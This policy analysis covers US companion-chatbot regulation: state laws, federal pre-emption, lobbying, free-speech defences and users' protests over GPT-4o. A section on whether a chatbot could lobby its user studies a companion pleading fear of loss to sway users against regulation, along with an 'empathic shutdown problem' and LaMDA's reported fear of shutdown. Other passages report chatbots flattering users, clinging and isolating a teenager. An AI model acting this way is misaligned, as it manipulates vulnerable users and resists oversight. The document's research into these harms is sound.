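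California's SB 243 covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship, as quoted in Mondaq's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) groups Washington's law with SB 243. New York and Oregon cover systems designed to simulate a relationship, using much the same three-part test as the vetoed AB 1064: memory, unprompted emotional questions and a continuing personal dialogue. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover anything that simulates human conversation, with exemptions.

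ChatGPT almost certainly fits the first and third versions. Under the second, OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as an assistant and that ChatGPT rarely asks about a user's feelings unprompted.

In February 2026 TechNet (2026) testified on a Maine bill to keep children away from chatbots with "human-like features". It warned that the phrase could cover character-based entertainment and learning tools that encourage pupils. It asked that only the attorney general enforce the law, and that legislators adopt New York's three-part definition, which it wrote out for them to insert. Five months earlier, TechNet had joined the CCIA letter criticizing AB 1064's version of that definition as too broad. TechNet may simply have preferred New York's wording to Maine's. But AB 1064 imposed much heavier duties than New York's law, so whether a trade association considers a definition too broad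 probably depends on the duties attached to it. The Maine bill did not pass.

In May, NetChoice (2026) made a weaker version of the argument against Illinois SB 316, claiming that the bill would cover cloud infrastructure and customer relationship management software. But by NetChoice's own description, the bill applied to systems designed to simulate ongoing human-like relationships, and the software that sales teams use to track customers does not do that.

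The argument is stronger for products with more than one use. Oregon exempts software that operates "solely" for purposes such as education, customer service or productivity, and California's exemption uses "only". A tutoring chatbot that remembers a pupil and asks whether they are worried about an exam might lose the exemption, even if no one would call it a companion. Legislators could fix this by exempting tools whose main purpose is education, but that would give a companion company a reason to add some lessons and market its product as a tutor. The Colorado amendment avoids the problem for built-in features because its test is whether the designers intended companionship.

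### Do age rules force companies to collect more data?

NetChoice also objected that the Illinois bill would treat a company as knowing a user's age based on any information or marketing inference it held. It argued that companies would collect more data to protect themselves. The wording, as NetChoice describes it, could just as easily lead companies to collect less, because they would then have less information from which to infer a user's age. A company that already guesses users' ages to sell advertising would only have to use the same guess to protect children.

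The objection is much stronger against a duty to find out users' ages, such as Colorado's, which affects adults as well as children. Georgia requires companies to estimate ages only in proportion to the risk that a minor will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. TechNet pointed out that a family may share one smart speaker, a practical problem that neither approach easily solves.

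TechNet also warned Maine that courts had blocked similar age-verification laws in seven states. Its list included Mississippi, although the Supreme Court had refused to block that state's law six months earlier. Some states avoid the need to verify ages by applying their restrictions to every user, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). That protects privacy but also limits what adults can do with a companion.

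### Twelve states, or fifteen

In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Gluck and Fryc's wider list of chatbot laws adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. California and New York passed stronger laws that autumn, but both states were already on the two lists.

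All twelve states require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. By September, all but New York and Rhode Island had also imposed special duties to minors. These generally include parental controls and measures against sexual content, emotional dependence and rewards for longer use. The laws differ more in their details. For example, Oregon requires a reminder every three hours for minors, while Washington requires one every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

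New York added its own duties toward minors on 28 October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. ABC News reports that it prohibits about a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy, and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The law's limits on attachment are strict, but only the attorney general appears to have power to sue under it, which is the kind of enforcement the industry prefers. Gluck warned that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. She also expects that other states could use the New York and California laws as models when their legislatures return in 2027.

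## Washington: pre-emption, election money and the free-speech defence

Companies that disliked the new state chatbot laws could keep fighting them state by state or ask the federal government to override them all, as tobacco companies had asked states to override town councils. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

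### Congress refuses twice

In May 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate could pass the bill without Democratic votes, but only if nearly all Republicans supported it. *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley calling the moratorium "really terrible policy". Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, feared it would block a Tennessee law that protects artists from AI imitations.

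Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate. It would have spared child-safety laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that companies could use this condition to attack those laws. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had lost, so the opposition was smaller than the margin suggests.

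Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but gave up after another backlash from both parties, according to the New Jersey Globe. *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that 36 state attorneys general had warned Congress of "disastrous consequences". Some of the world's richest companies had now failed twice in one year to get the law they wanted, despite a sympathetic White House and a Republican Congress.

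### An executive order with an exemption for children

President Trump took a step towards pre-empting state AI laws on 11 December 2025 by signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers burdensome, and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them.

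An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress or a court can, as Baker Botts explains. EPIC has contested on similar grounds every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But the order can make legislators more cautious. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah legislators that an AI transparency bill was "unfixable". Baker Botts calls this the first known case of the White House directly pressing a state legislator on AI policy.

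The order also directs officials to draft a pre-emption law for Congress that would leave some subjects to the states. The first subject listed is "child safety protections", according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*. Baker Botts concludes that this exemption probably protects the core of most chatbot bills from pre-emption, since nearly all of them focus on minors.

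The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* notes that the order's exemption for child-safety laws applies only to section 8, which covers recommendations to Congress. Nothing in that section stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law. But a lawsuit to defend chatbots that flirt with 14-year-olds would be politically awkward for any administration, so these laws are probably safer than the exemption's wording makes them.

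The exemption matters for companion products because most of the strict state rules apply only to minors. The table shows how a broad pre-emption law from Congress with the same exemption would affect some typical rules.

| State rule | Whom it protects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated romance with minors | Minors | Survives |
| No guilt when a minor says goodbye | Minors | Survives |
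| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Everyone | Exposed for adults |
| Protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Everyone | Exposed for adults |
| Right of an injured user to sue | Everyone | Exposed for adults |

A state could argue that a rule covering all users is also a child-safety rule, because companies often cannot tell who is a child. Baker Botts still considers laws that cover all users, such as Oregon's, more vulnerable. States have written hardly any attachment rules for adults, so the greater effect may be on future laws. A state that tried to limit emotional manipulation of adults would risk a federal lawsuit, while one that protected only minors would be fairly safe. Companies would benefit, since adults pay for most subscriptions.

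### Pre-emption becomes a bargaining chip

By 2026 the White House was offering protections for minors in return. Its framework for Congress recommended age assurance for AI tools that minors are likely to use, and parental control over privacy settings and screen time, according to K-12 Dive.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026) described a larger trade in June. States would lose the power to regulate AI for three years, and Congress would pass the child-safety bill KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which gives people a property right in their voice and likeness. Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium a year earlier, was leading the negotiations. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), her office described the pre-emption as limited to certain subjects,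 but it would still cover some child-safety laws. If so, the deal would have overridden some of the laws that the executive order had promised to spare.

The NO FAKES Act matters to makers of persona AI because many of their characters imitate real people. The bill would expose platforms to penalties of up to $750,000 per work if they made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised imitations. YouTube and TikTok supported it, while NetChoice, a trade association that has sued many states over social media laws, opposed it.

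Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a separate draft in the House. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as pre-empting state laws on AI development. Most companion laws regulate how a finished product treats its users, so many would probably survive. However, a company could argue that a rule against flattery regulates AI development, because models learn to flatter during training.

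The House passed the KIDS Act on different terms that month. Its chatbot provisions come from a bill called the SAFE Bots Act, which Zweifel-Keegan summarises as transparency requirements, a break after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental health safeguards. The version a committee approved in March did not let states set stricter rules, and might have replaced Washington state's hourly reminders for minors with a weaker national rule, much as Congress used a weak cigarette label to block stronger ones. The late compromise removed that risk. Roll Call reported that Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling".

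Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and plan to introduce many AI bills when they take over in January, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects strong opposition from the Trump administration.

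Pre-emption could still happen under Democratic control. Representative Ted Lieu, who helps to lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, told Axios that he asks technology companies whether they want regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress (*Inside Democrats' AI division*). Companies might accept fairly strict federal rules in exchange for a single standard. Any such law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

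### The GUARD Act

The strictest federal proposal on companions is the GUARD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote with three other senators. It would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Every chatbot would have to tell users that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves.

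On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0, while parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries watched. Blumenthal compared chatbot companies' promises to those of social media firms and said, "I'm done with 'trust us'" (statement from his office, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*). Hawley told Fox News that the committee had overcome what he described as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*, 2026).

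The bill would change little for Character.AI, which had already closed open-ended chat to minors. Meta had also already stopped teenagers from using its AI characters. The bill would affect general-purpose firms more, because it would require age verification for all users and define a chatbot as any system whose answers are not "fully predetermined" by its developers. That definition covers customer service tools and perhaps search engines. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI companions* reports that civil-liberties groups fear minors would lose help with homework.

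The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that companies facing large fines "won't parse small distinctions" and will block minors altogether. K-12 Dive puts the maximum penalty at $100,000 per offence. Character.AI earned about 44 cents per user per month, so one such penalty would equal a year's revenue from roughly 19,000 users. A company facing that risk would rather turn away thousands of harmless teenage customers than allow one conversation that could bring a fine.

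Ambrose (2026) makes a related case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that has received money from large technology companies. Ambrose argues that bans and age verification have already failed for social media, and recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These recommendations are close to what OpenAI supported in California. Ambrose is reasonably concerned about cutting children off from useful tools, but parental controls help only children whose parents use them, and British research on loot boxes found that many parents do not understand what they are meant to control.

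The Senate had not scheduled a vote on the GUARD Act by 4 May (PYMNTS, *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act*, 2026), and other chatbot bills soon competed with it. In June the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader bill covering safety, privacy and parental controls (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July the Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican Jon Husted proposed banning romantic interactions with minors but not companions themselves (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

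Senators risk little by voting unanimously for a bill in committee if it goes no further. KOSA had stalled in the House after winning 91 votes in the Senate, so even a near-unanimous Senate vote doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children, and use the personal information users share.

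The companies' answers could provide some of the evidence that internal documents provided in the tobacco cases, without anyone having to win a lawsuit. But the FTC does not have to publish each company's answers, and these studies can be slow. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The inquiry also concentrates on children and teenagers, and leaves out the makers of Replika and Nomi.

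### Lobbying totals and election money

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Meta's total rose by about $2 million in 2025, to about $26 million. OpenAI's rose from about $1.8 million to about $3 million that year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spends well over $10 million a year, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spends a few million. Character.AI never lobbied on this scale.

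It is hard to tell from these totals how much Meta spent lobbying on companion chatbots, because the filings do not divide spending between bills and Meta also lobbies on subjects such as privacy, tax and trade. Companies also do not have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill. Meta's dues to trade associations pay for further lobbying, which the associations report under their own names. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying do not have to register.

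Election spending is easier to see. American law lets political committees known as super PACs raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By February 2026, AI companies and their investors had put large sums into these committees and allied groups.

| Group | Main backers | Money by February 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $125 million raised | Elect candidates who favour one national set of AI rules |
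| Meta's own committees | Meta | $65 million committed | Elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Elect candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act does not specifically address companions, but a broad pre-emption law won by such a campaign would affect companion laws as well.

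The AI committees share some donors with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and follow the approach it used in 2024. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Other politicians could still see that the industry might spend against them if they opposed it, and that prospect can deter them even when the targeted candidate wins.

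Leading the Future and Meta supported politicians from both parties, so the Democratic victory in 2026 was not automatically a defeat for them. But the $190 million they had raised or committed by February did not stop the winners from pursuing AI regulation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes Democrats preparing new rules a month after the election. AI companies also do not form a single lobby, since Anthropic's donation supported candidates on the other side of the argument about state laws.

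### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

A company that loses in a legislature can still ask a court to block the law on First Amendment grounds. Its case would depend largely on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

The leading case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after spending several hours a day with one of the app's characters. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars lawsuits over harmful speech. It cited earlier cases in which families had failed to hold musicians or the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons* responsible for a suicide, and argued that its users have a right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produces it. It did not rely on Section 230, the social media companies' usual defence.

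In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than about the ideas in its conversations.

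The judge left open whether chatbots have free-speech rights, although the Tech Oversight Project told its readers that she had rejected the "absurd claim" that they do. Her ruling does not bind any other court, and no appeals court reviewed it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled with the families who had sued. The terms are not public. The settlement ended the risk of a large verdict and, for the whole industry, the risk that an appeals court would rule in this case that chatbot output is not speech.

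### The argument for protection

The best argument for having courts protect chatbot output rests on the reader's rights, so it does not require a chatbot to have any. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The American readers had constitutional rights to assert even though the foreign publishers did not. By this argument, an adult who wants to talk with a fictional character about grief, sex or religion has the same right to read the reply as to read a novel.

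Defenders add that people make the expressive choices behind a chatbot. A company chooses the values it trains into its model, and a user may spend weeks writing a character's history and manner of speaking. The Supreme Court has extended free-speech protection to video games, which also respond to the player. Defenders also argue that if a jury could award damages whenever a conversation contributed to harm, companies would make their chatbots avoid every painful subject, and a lonely teenager who raised one would get a refusal or a helpline number.

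They also distrust the officials who would apply the rules. A New York bill that Baker Botts describes would have stopped chatbots from using personal pronouns or expressing personal opinions to minors. A state with that power could also use it against opinions it dislikes.

The best reply to the free-speech defence is that many companion rules concern what a product does to its user, regardless of the ideas it expresses. When a character begs a child to stay, the purpose is to prolong the session, whatever words it uses. Unlike a novel, a companion can also detect that a user is about to leave and change what it says next. But a court would still have to read the words to decide whether a character was begging, so this argument supports age-check requirements better than limits on simulated romance or flattery.

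Existing case law suggests that some rules would be easier to defend than others. Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, so a rule requiring chatbots to say they are AI is fairly safe. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling helps states that want age checks for sexually explicit chatbots, but not necessarily for ordinary conversation. Limits on affection or flattery, which would cost companies the most, are also the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because they apply to what the chatbot expresses.

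### How a threatened lawsuit changes a bill

Many of the state chatbot laws take effect in 2027, so the main court tests are probably still to come. But companies can benefit before any court rules by warning legislators that a bill is unconstitutional, as the trade associations did in California. The state's attorney general, who would have to defend the law, may then recommend cuts, as Hawaii's did with the limits on romantic and sentient personas. The bill's sponsor often accepts a narrower version rather than risk losing all of it.

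A sponsor might drop adults from a bill even if the full version would probably survive in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full attachment rule would prevent 100 serious harms a year and has a 60% chance of surviving, while a version that covers only minors would prevent 70 and has a 90% chance. The full rule would prevent 60 harms a year on average and the narrow one 63, so the sponsor chooses the narrow one.

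Losing a constitutional rights case also costs a state more than it costs a trade association, because the court can order the state to pay the winner's legal fees, while an association that loses usually pays only its own. Legislators with small budgets therefore have reason to take a threat to sue seriously, even if they think the association is wrong.

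## Attached users as a political force

The free-speech defence of companion chatbots rests on their users' rights. Those users could also influence the law more directly by voting, protesting and contacting legislators. Philip Morris had to fund a smokers' alliance, but some chatbot users have campaigned on their own initiative, out of loyalty to a product or grief for it.

Attachment could create political pressure in three ways. Users can organise themselves, a company can urge them to lobby for it, or a chatbot can argue about policy with its user. Only the first is well documented for companion AI, and so far users have mostly protested against companies, not lawmakers.

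### Replika's partial retreat

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Companions that had flirted with their users for months began to turn them down. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that many users treated the change as their companion's death and accused the company of betrayal. It is unclear how many people protested.

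In March Luka restored erotic role-play only for users who had joined before 1 February, although Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Luka may have acted out of sympathy for grieving users, or because many subscribers had paid for the feature it took away.

Users don't always protest. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to a study by Jaime Banks that Lai discusses. The economist Albert Hirschman called it "exit" when unhappy customers leave and "voice" when they stay and complain. Users who believe a companion can survive a move have less reason to campaign.

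### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o was known for its warm style, and many of its users did not believe their companions could move to another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

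Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts under the hashtag over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half used the language of rights. That subset is small, but it suggests that a legal ban on a companion would also provoke arguments about freedom.

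*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours of the reaction and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that attachment gives companies and regulators less time in which they can easily change a system for safety reasons, because users later experience the change as losing a companion.

OpenAI's retreat in August 2025 fits that argument, but its later retirement of GPT-4o fits it less well. The company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite heavier protest than in August. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and the number of posts peaked around the retirement.

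That is about ten posts per account, from a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time it had also given two weeks' notice, and families were suing it over conversations with the model. It had already described GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to produce "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The larger protest achieved less, probably because OpenAI now faced more risk if it gave in and could refuse more easily.

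Wu also sorted the demands in the 27,560 posts that made one. A post could make more than one demand.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or delusional | 13% |
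| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, did the sorting and Wu had not finished checking its reliability. They still show that loyalty to a product is different from loyalty to the company that makes it. A law requiring notice before a company retires a model would meet some of these demands and restrict OpenAI, so attached users could end up supporting regulation.

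### Teenagers shut out of Character.AI

In 2025, Character.AI gave users under 18 less than a month's notice that it would ban them from open-ended chat, and it limited their chat time until the ban took effect. On the app's Reddit forum, some teenagers were angry or heartbroken. Others said they were disappointed but thought the ban might help them stop using an app they felt addicted to. No reliable count of the protesters exists.

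Character.AI kept its ban on open-ended chat for minors and offered them interactive stories instead. The ban was still in place when the company filed for bankruptcy a year later. Teenagers had little leverage because they can't vote, they held only about a tenth of the app's American accounts, and regulators and bereaved families were pressing the company in the opposite direction. By contrast, when Luka and OpenAI restored what they had removed, they did so mainly for established or paying customers.

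### What a company gains by mobilising its users

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies whose business plans depend on changing the law. Such a company may start operating in a legal grey area, grow until it is "too big to ban" and then ask its users for political support. The method works best when a company has many users, contacts them often and sells something that matters to their identity. Companion apps meet the last two conditions unusually well.

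In 2015, Airbnb mobilized its users in San Francisco against a ballot measure that would have limited short-term rentals. It spent $8.4 million to defeat the measure, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Chris Lehane, who ran Airbnb's policy work, later moved to OpenAI, but OpenAI's California ballot campaign sought help from child-safety groups instead of users.

A popular company may not need to lobby. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) argues that large platforms benefit from the "tacit allegiance" of consumers. Politicians avoid disrupting a service that people use every day because they expect trouble if they do. This differs from the older idea that politicians defer to business because they fear losing jobs or investment. It also differs from Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since the company gains from the public's involvement.

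The alliance can break if users discover that their interests conflict with the company's, or if an event leads them to think as citizens instead of consumers. Culpepper and Thelen's examples include Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance, which turned Europeans against the platforms and helped strengthen the European Union's privacy law. In an interview for Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Thelen adds that Danish unions campaigned successfully against Uber by appealing to people as taxpayers and citizens.

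By this account, ChatGPT may have some of Amazon's political protection, while Replika and Nomi are too small to have much. Far more people may feel some attachment to a chatbot than use companion apps. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite a national survey in which about a quarter of American AI users had turned to AI for emotional support.

In one study, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal matters with an AI rose by 11.6%, and the preference for discussing them with a human fell by 10.3%. Preferences barely changed among people who discussed impersonal topics. This slight shift toward chatbots falls far short of a willingness to campaign for them.

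### TikTok's calls to Congress

TikTok's campaign of March 2024 shows how this kind of mobilisation can go wrong. Congress was considering a bill to make the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell it. On 7 March, the day of a committee vote, TikTok showed American users a message urging them to call their representatives. According to a press account quoted in the House China Select Committee's *Letter to FTC re TikTok* (2024), the screen's only button was "Call Now", which gave users a phone number after they entered their zip code, and anyone who did not want to call had to quit the app and reopen it.

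Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* reports that some offices received as many as 50 calls. Others received hundreds, at times more than 20 a minute, and a few temporarily shut off their phones, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*.

Many of the callers did not help TikTok. The office of Ashley Hinson, an Iowa congresswoman, said most of them "sounded like they were in middle school" (McCullough, 2024, *TikTok users call Iowa Congress members after app warns of congressional ban*). Semafor mentions a caller who threatened suicide if the app disappeared. The committee approved the bill 50–0 that afternoon. Its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the campaign had only exposed TikTok's power over its users, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*.

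Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) attributes the unanimous vote partly to lawmakers' anger. But the bill already had bipartisan support, so the calls may have changed few votes. Congress passed the law in April 2024. From January 2025, President Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement. He had credited the app with helping him win young voters, so TikTok's popularity may eventually have helped it, even though the calls did not.

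No companion company is known to have run a similar campaign, but one could. Before Character.AI's bankruptcy, American adults had about 19 million accounts with the company. If one account holder in a thousand (an invented rate) had called the House of Representatives, each office would have received about 43 calls, close to what some offices reported in TikTok's case. The backlash could also be worse than the one TikTok faced. If a beloved character asked users to call Congress, supporters of an attachment rule could cite the request as evidence of the influence they wanted to limit.

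*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Kang, 2024) makes a democratic case for mobilising users. Taxi regulations had protected existing firms for decades with little public scrutiny, and Uber's popularity forced officials to reconsider them. The companion industry could likewise argue that legislators hear too little from the adults who use its products.

But a company's popularity influences only people who need votes. Kang points out that it helps little against private lawsuits, because a person with a right to sue has no reason to care how many customers the company has.

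### Could a chatbot lobby its own user?

A companion chatbot could turn its user against a bill without a pop-up. If the user mentioned the bill, the chatbot could say it was afraid of losing them. No one has documented a companion chatbot doing this to oppose its own regulation, but related research makes the possibility worth taking seriously.

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), Knox, Bradford and colleagues propose that people will want to protect a companion that expresses fear, suffering or need. They describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off an AI system even though they believe it is dangerous. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

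Some evidence supports the first step. In a 2018 experiment that Knox and colleagues cite, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it objected to being turned off, and many said they felt compassion for it. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, sought a lawyer for the company's LaMDA chatbot, which had reportedly said it feared being turned off. Google fired him after he disclosed confidential information. Replika users have also described feeling guilty about deleting a companion. None of this shows that users would oppose a law because a chatbot asked them to.

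Language models can be persuasive, too. Knox and colleagues cite several experiments in which models changed people's minds about as well as humans did, and suggest that a companion could be even more persuasive, because it has a lot of information about its user and the user is attached to it. Companies can also control what a chatbot says about politics. At one point, xAI's instructions to Grok limited what it said about President Trump and Elon Musk, who owns the company. A companion might also plead against a bill without being instructed to, just as the clinging replies in the farewell study may have come from fiction in the training data rather than from an instruction.

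Outsiders would struggle to detect this. Federal lobbying reports generally cover contact with officials, not appeals to the public, and conversations with companions are private. Users can also ask a chatbot to write their protests. Naito removed from the sample posts that seemed AI-generated, which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a campaign comes from users or a chatbot.

### The users' case

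Users' main argument is that companions help them. In Lai's online sample, one GPT-4o user said the model "brings me comfort and calms me down", and another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. In *The Real Her?* (Zhang and Li, 2025), 14 Chinese women in intimate relationships with AI companions described relief from stress and a chance to talk without worrying about the other person's reaction. Some also worried about relying on AI too much.

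Studies support part of this. Knox and colleagues cite research in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students described their own experience, and the survey had no comparison group. In the 28-day ChatGPT study, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may have led them to use it more.

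Users also object to other people deciding what is good for them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote to OpenAI. Another compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate. Adults who make this argument may understand what a chatbot is, and the law allows them many habits riskier than talking to one.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the GPT-4o protest can be understood as grief rather than a rational judgement about what the model could do. Wu found a more mixed set of reasons among posts that explained why the model should be kept: 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% said no other model was an equivalent replacement. The same person can also grieve for the model and reasonably complain that its replacement is worse.

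Attached users' views on chatbot laws are much less clear. The GPT-4o posts concern a company's decisions, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag do not represent everyone who uses a companion. Their objections to paternalism suggest that many would oppose a ban on simulated romance between adults and chatbots. They might welcome a rule that stopped a company from changing a companion overnight.

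### Bereaved parents

Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths are a rival constituency to attached users. In September 2025, Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, testified before a Senate committee. Shi and colleagues quote the Raine family's account, in which ChatGPT presented itself as closer to Adam than his family was. It told him his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that it was still there and still his friend.

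There are far fewer parents than users, but the parents have several advantages. They speak under their own names, while many users post anonymously and fear ridicule. The parents can also take a company to court. California has Adam's Law, but no American chatbot law is named after someone who said a companion had saved their life. Such a story is harder to verify, because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

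Parents and the users who object to paternalism often want compatible things. Parents have mostly asked for protections for minors, while these users mostly defend adults' choices. A law that limits attachment only for under-18s can satisfy many people on both sides, which may be another reason legislators have written so few attachment rules for adults.

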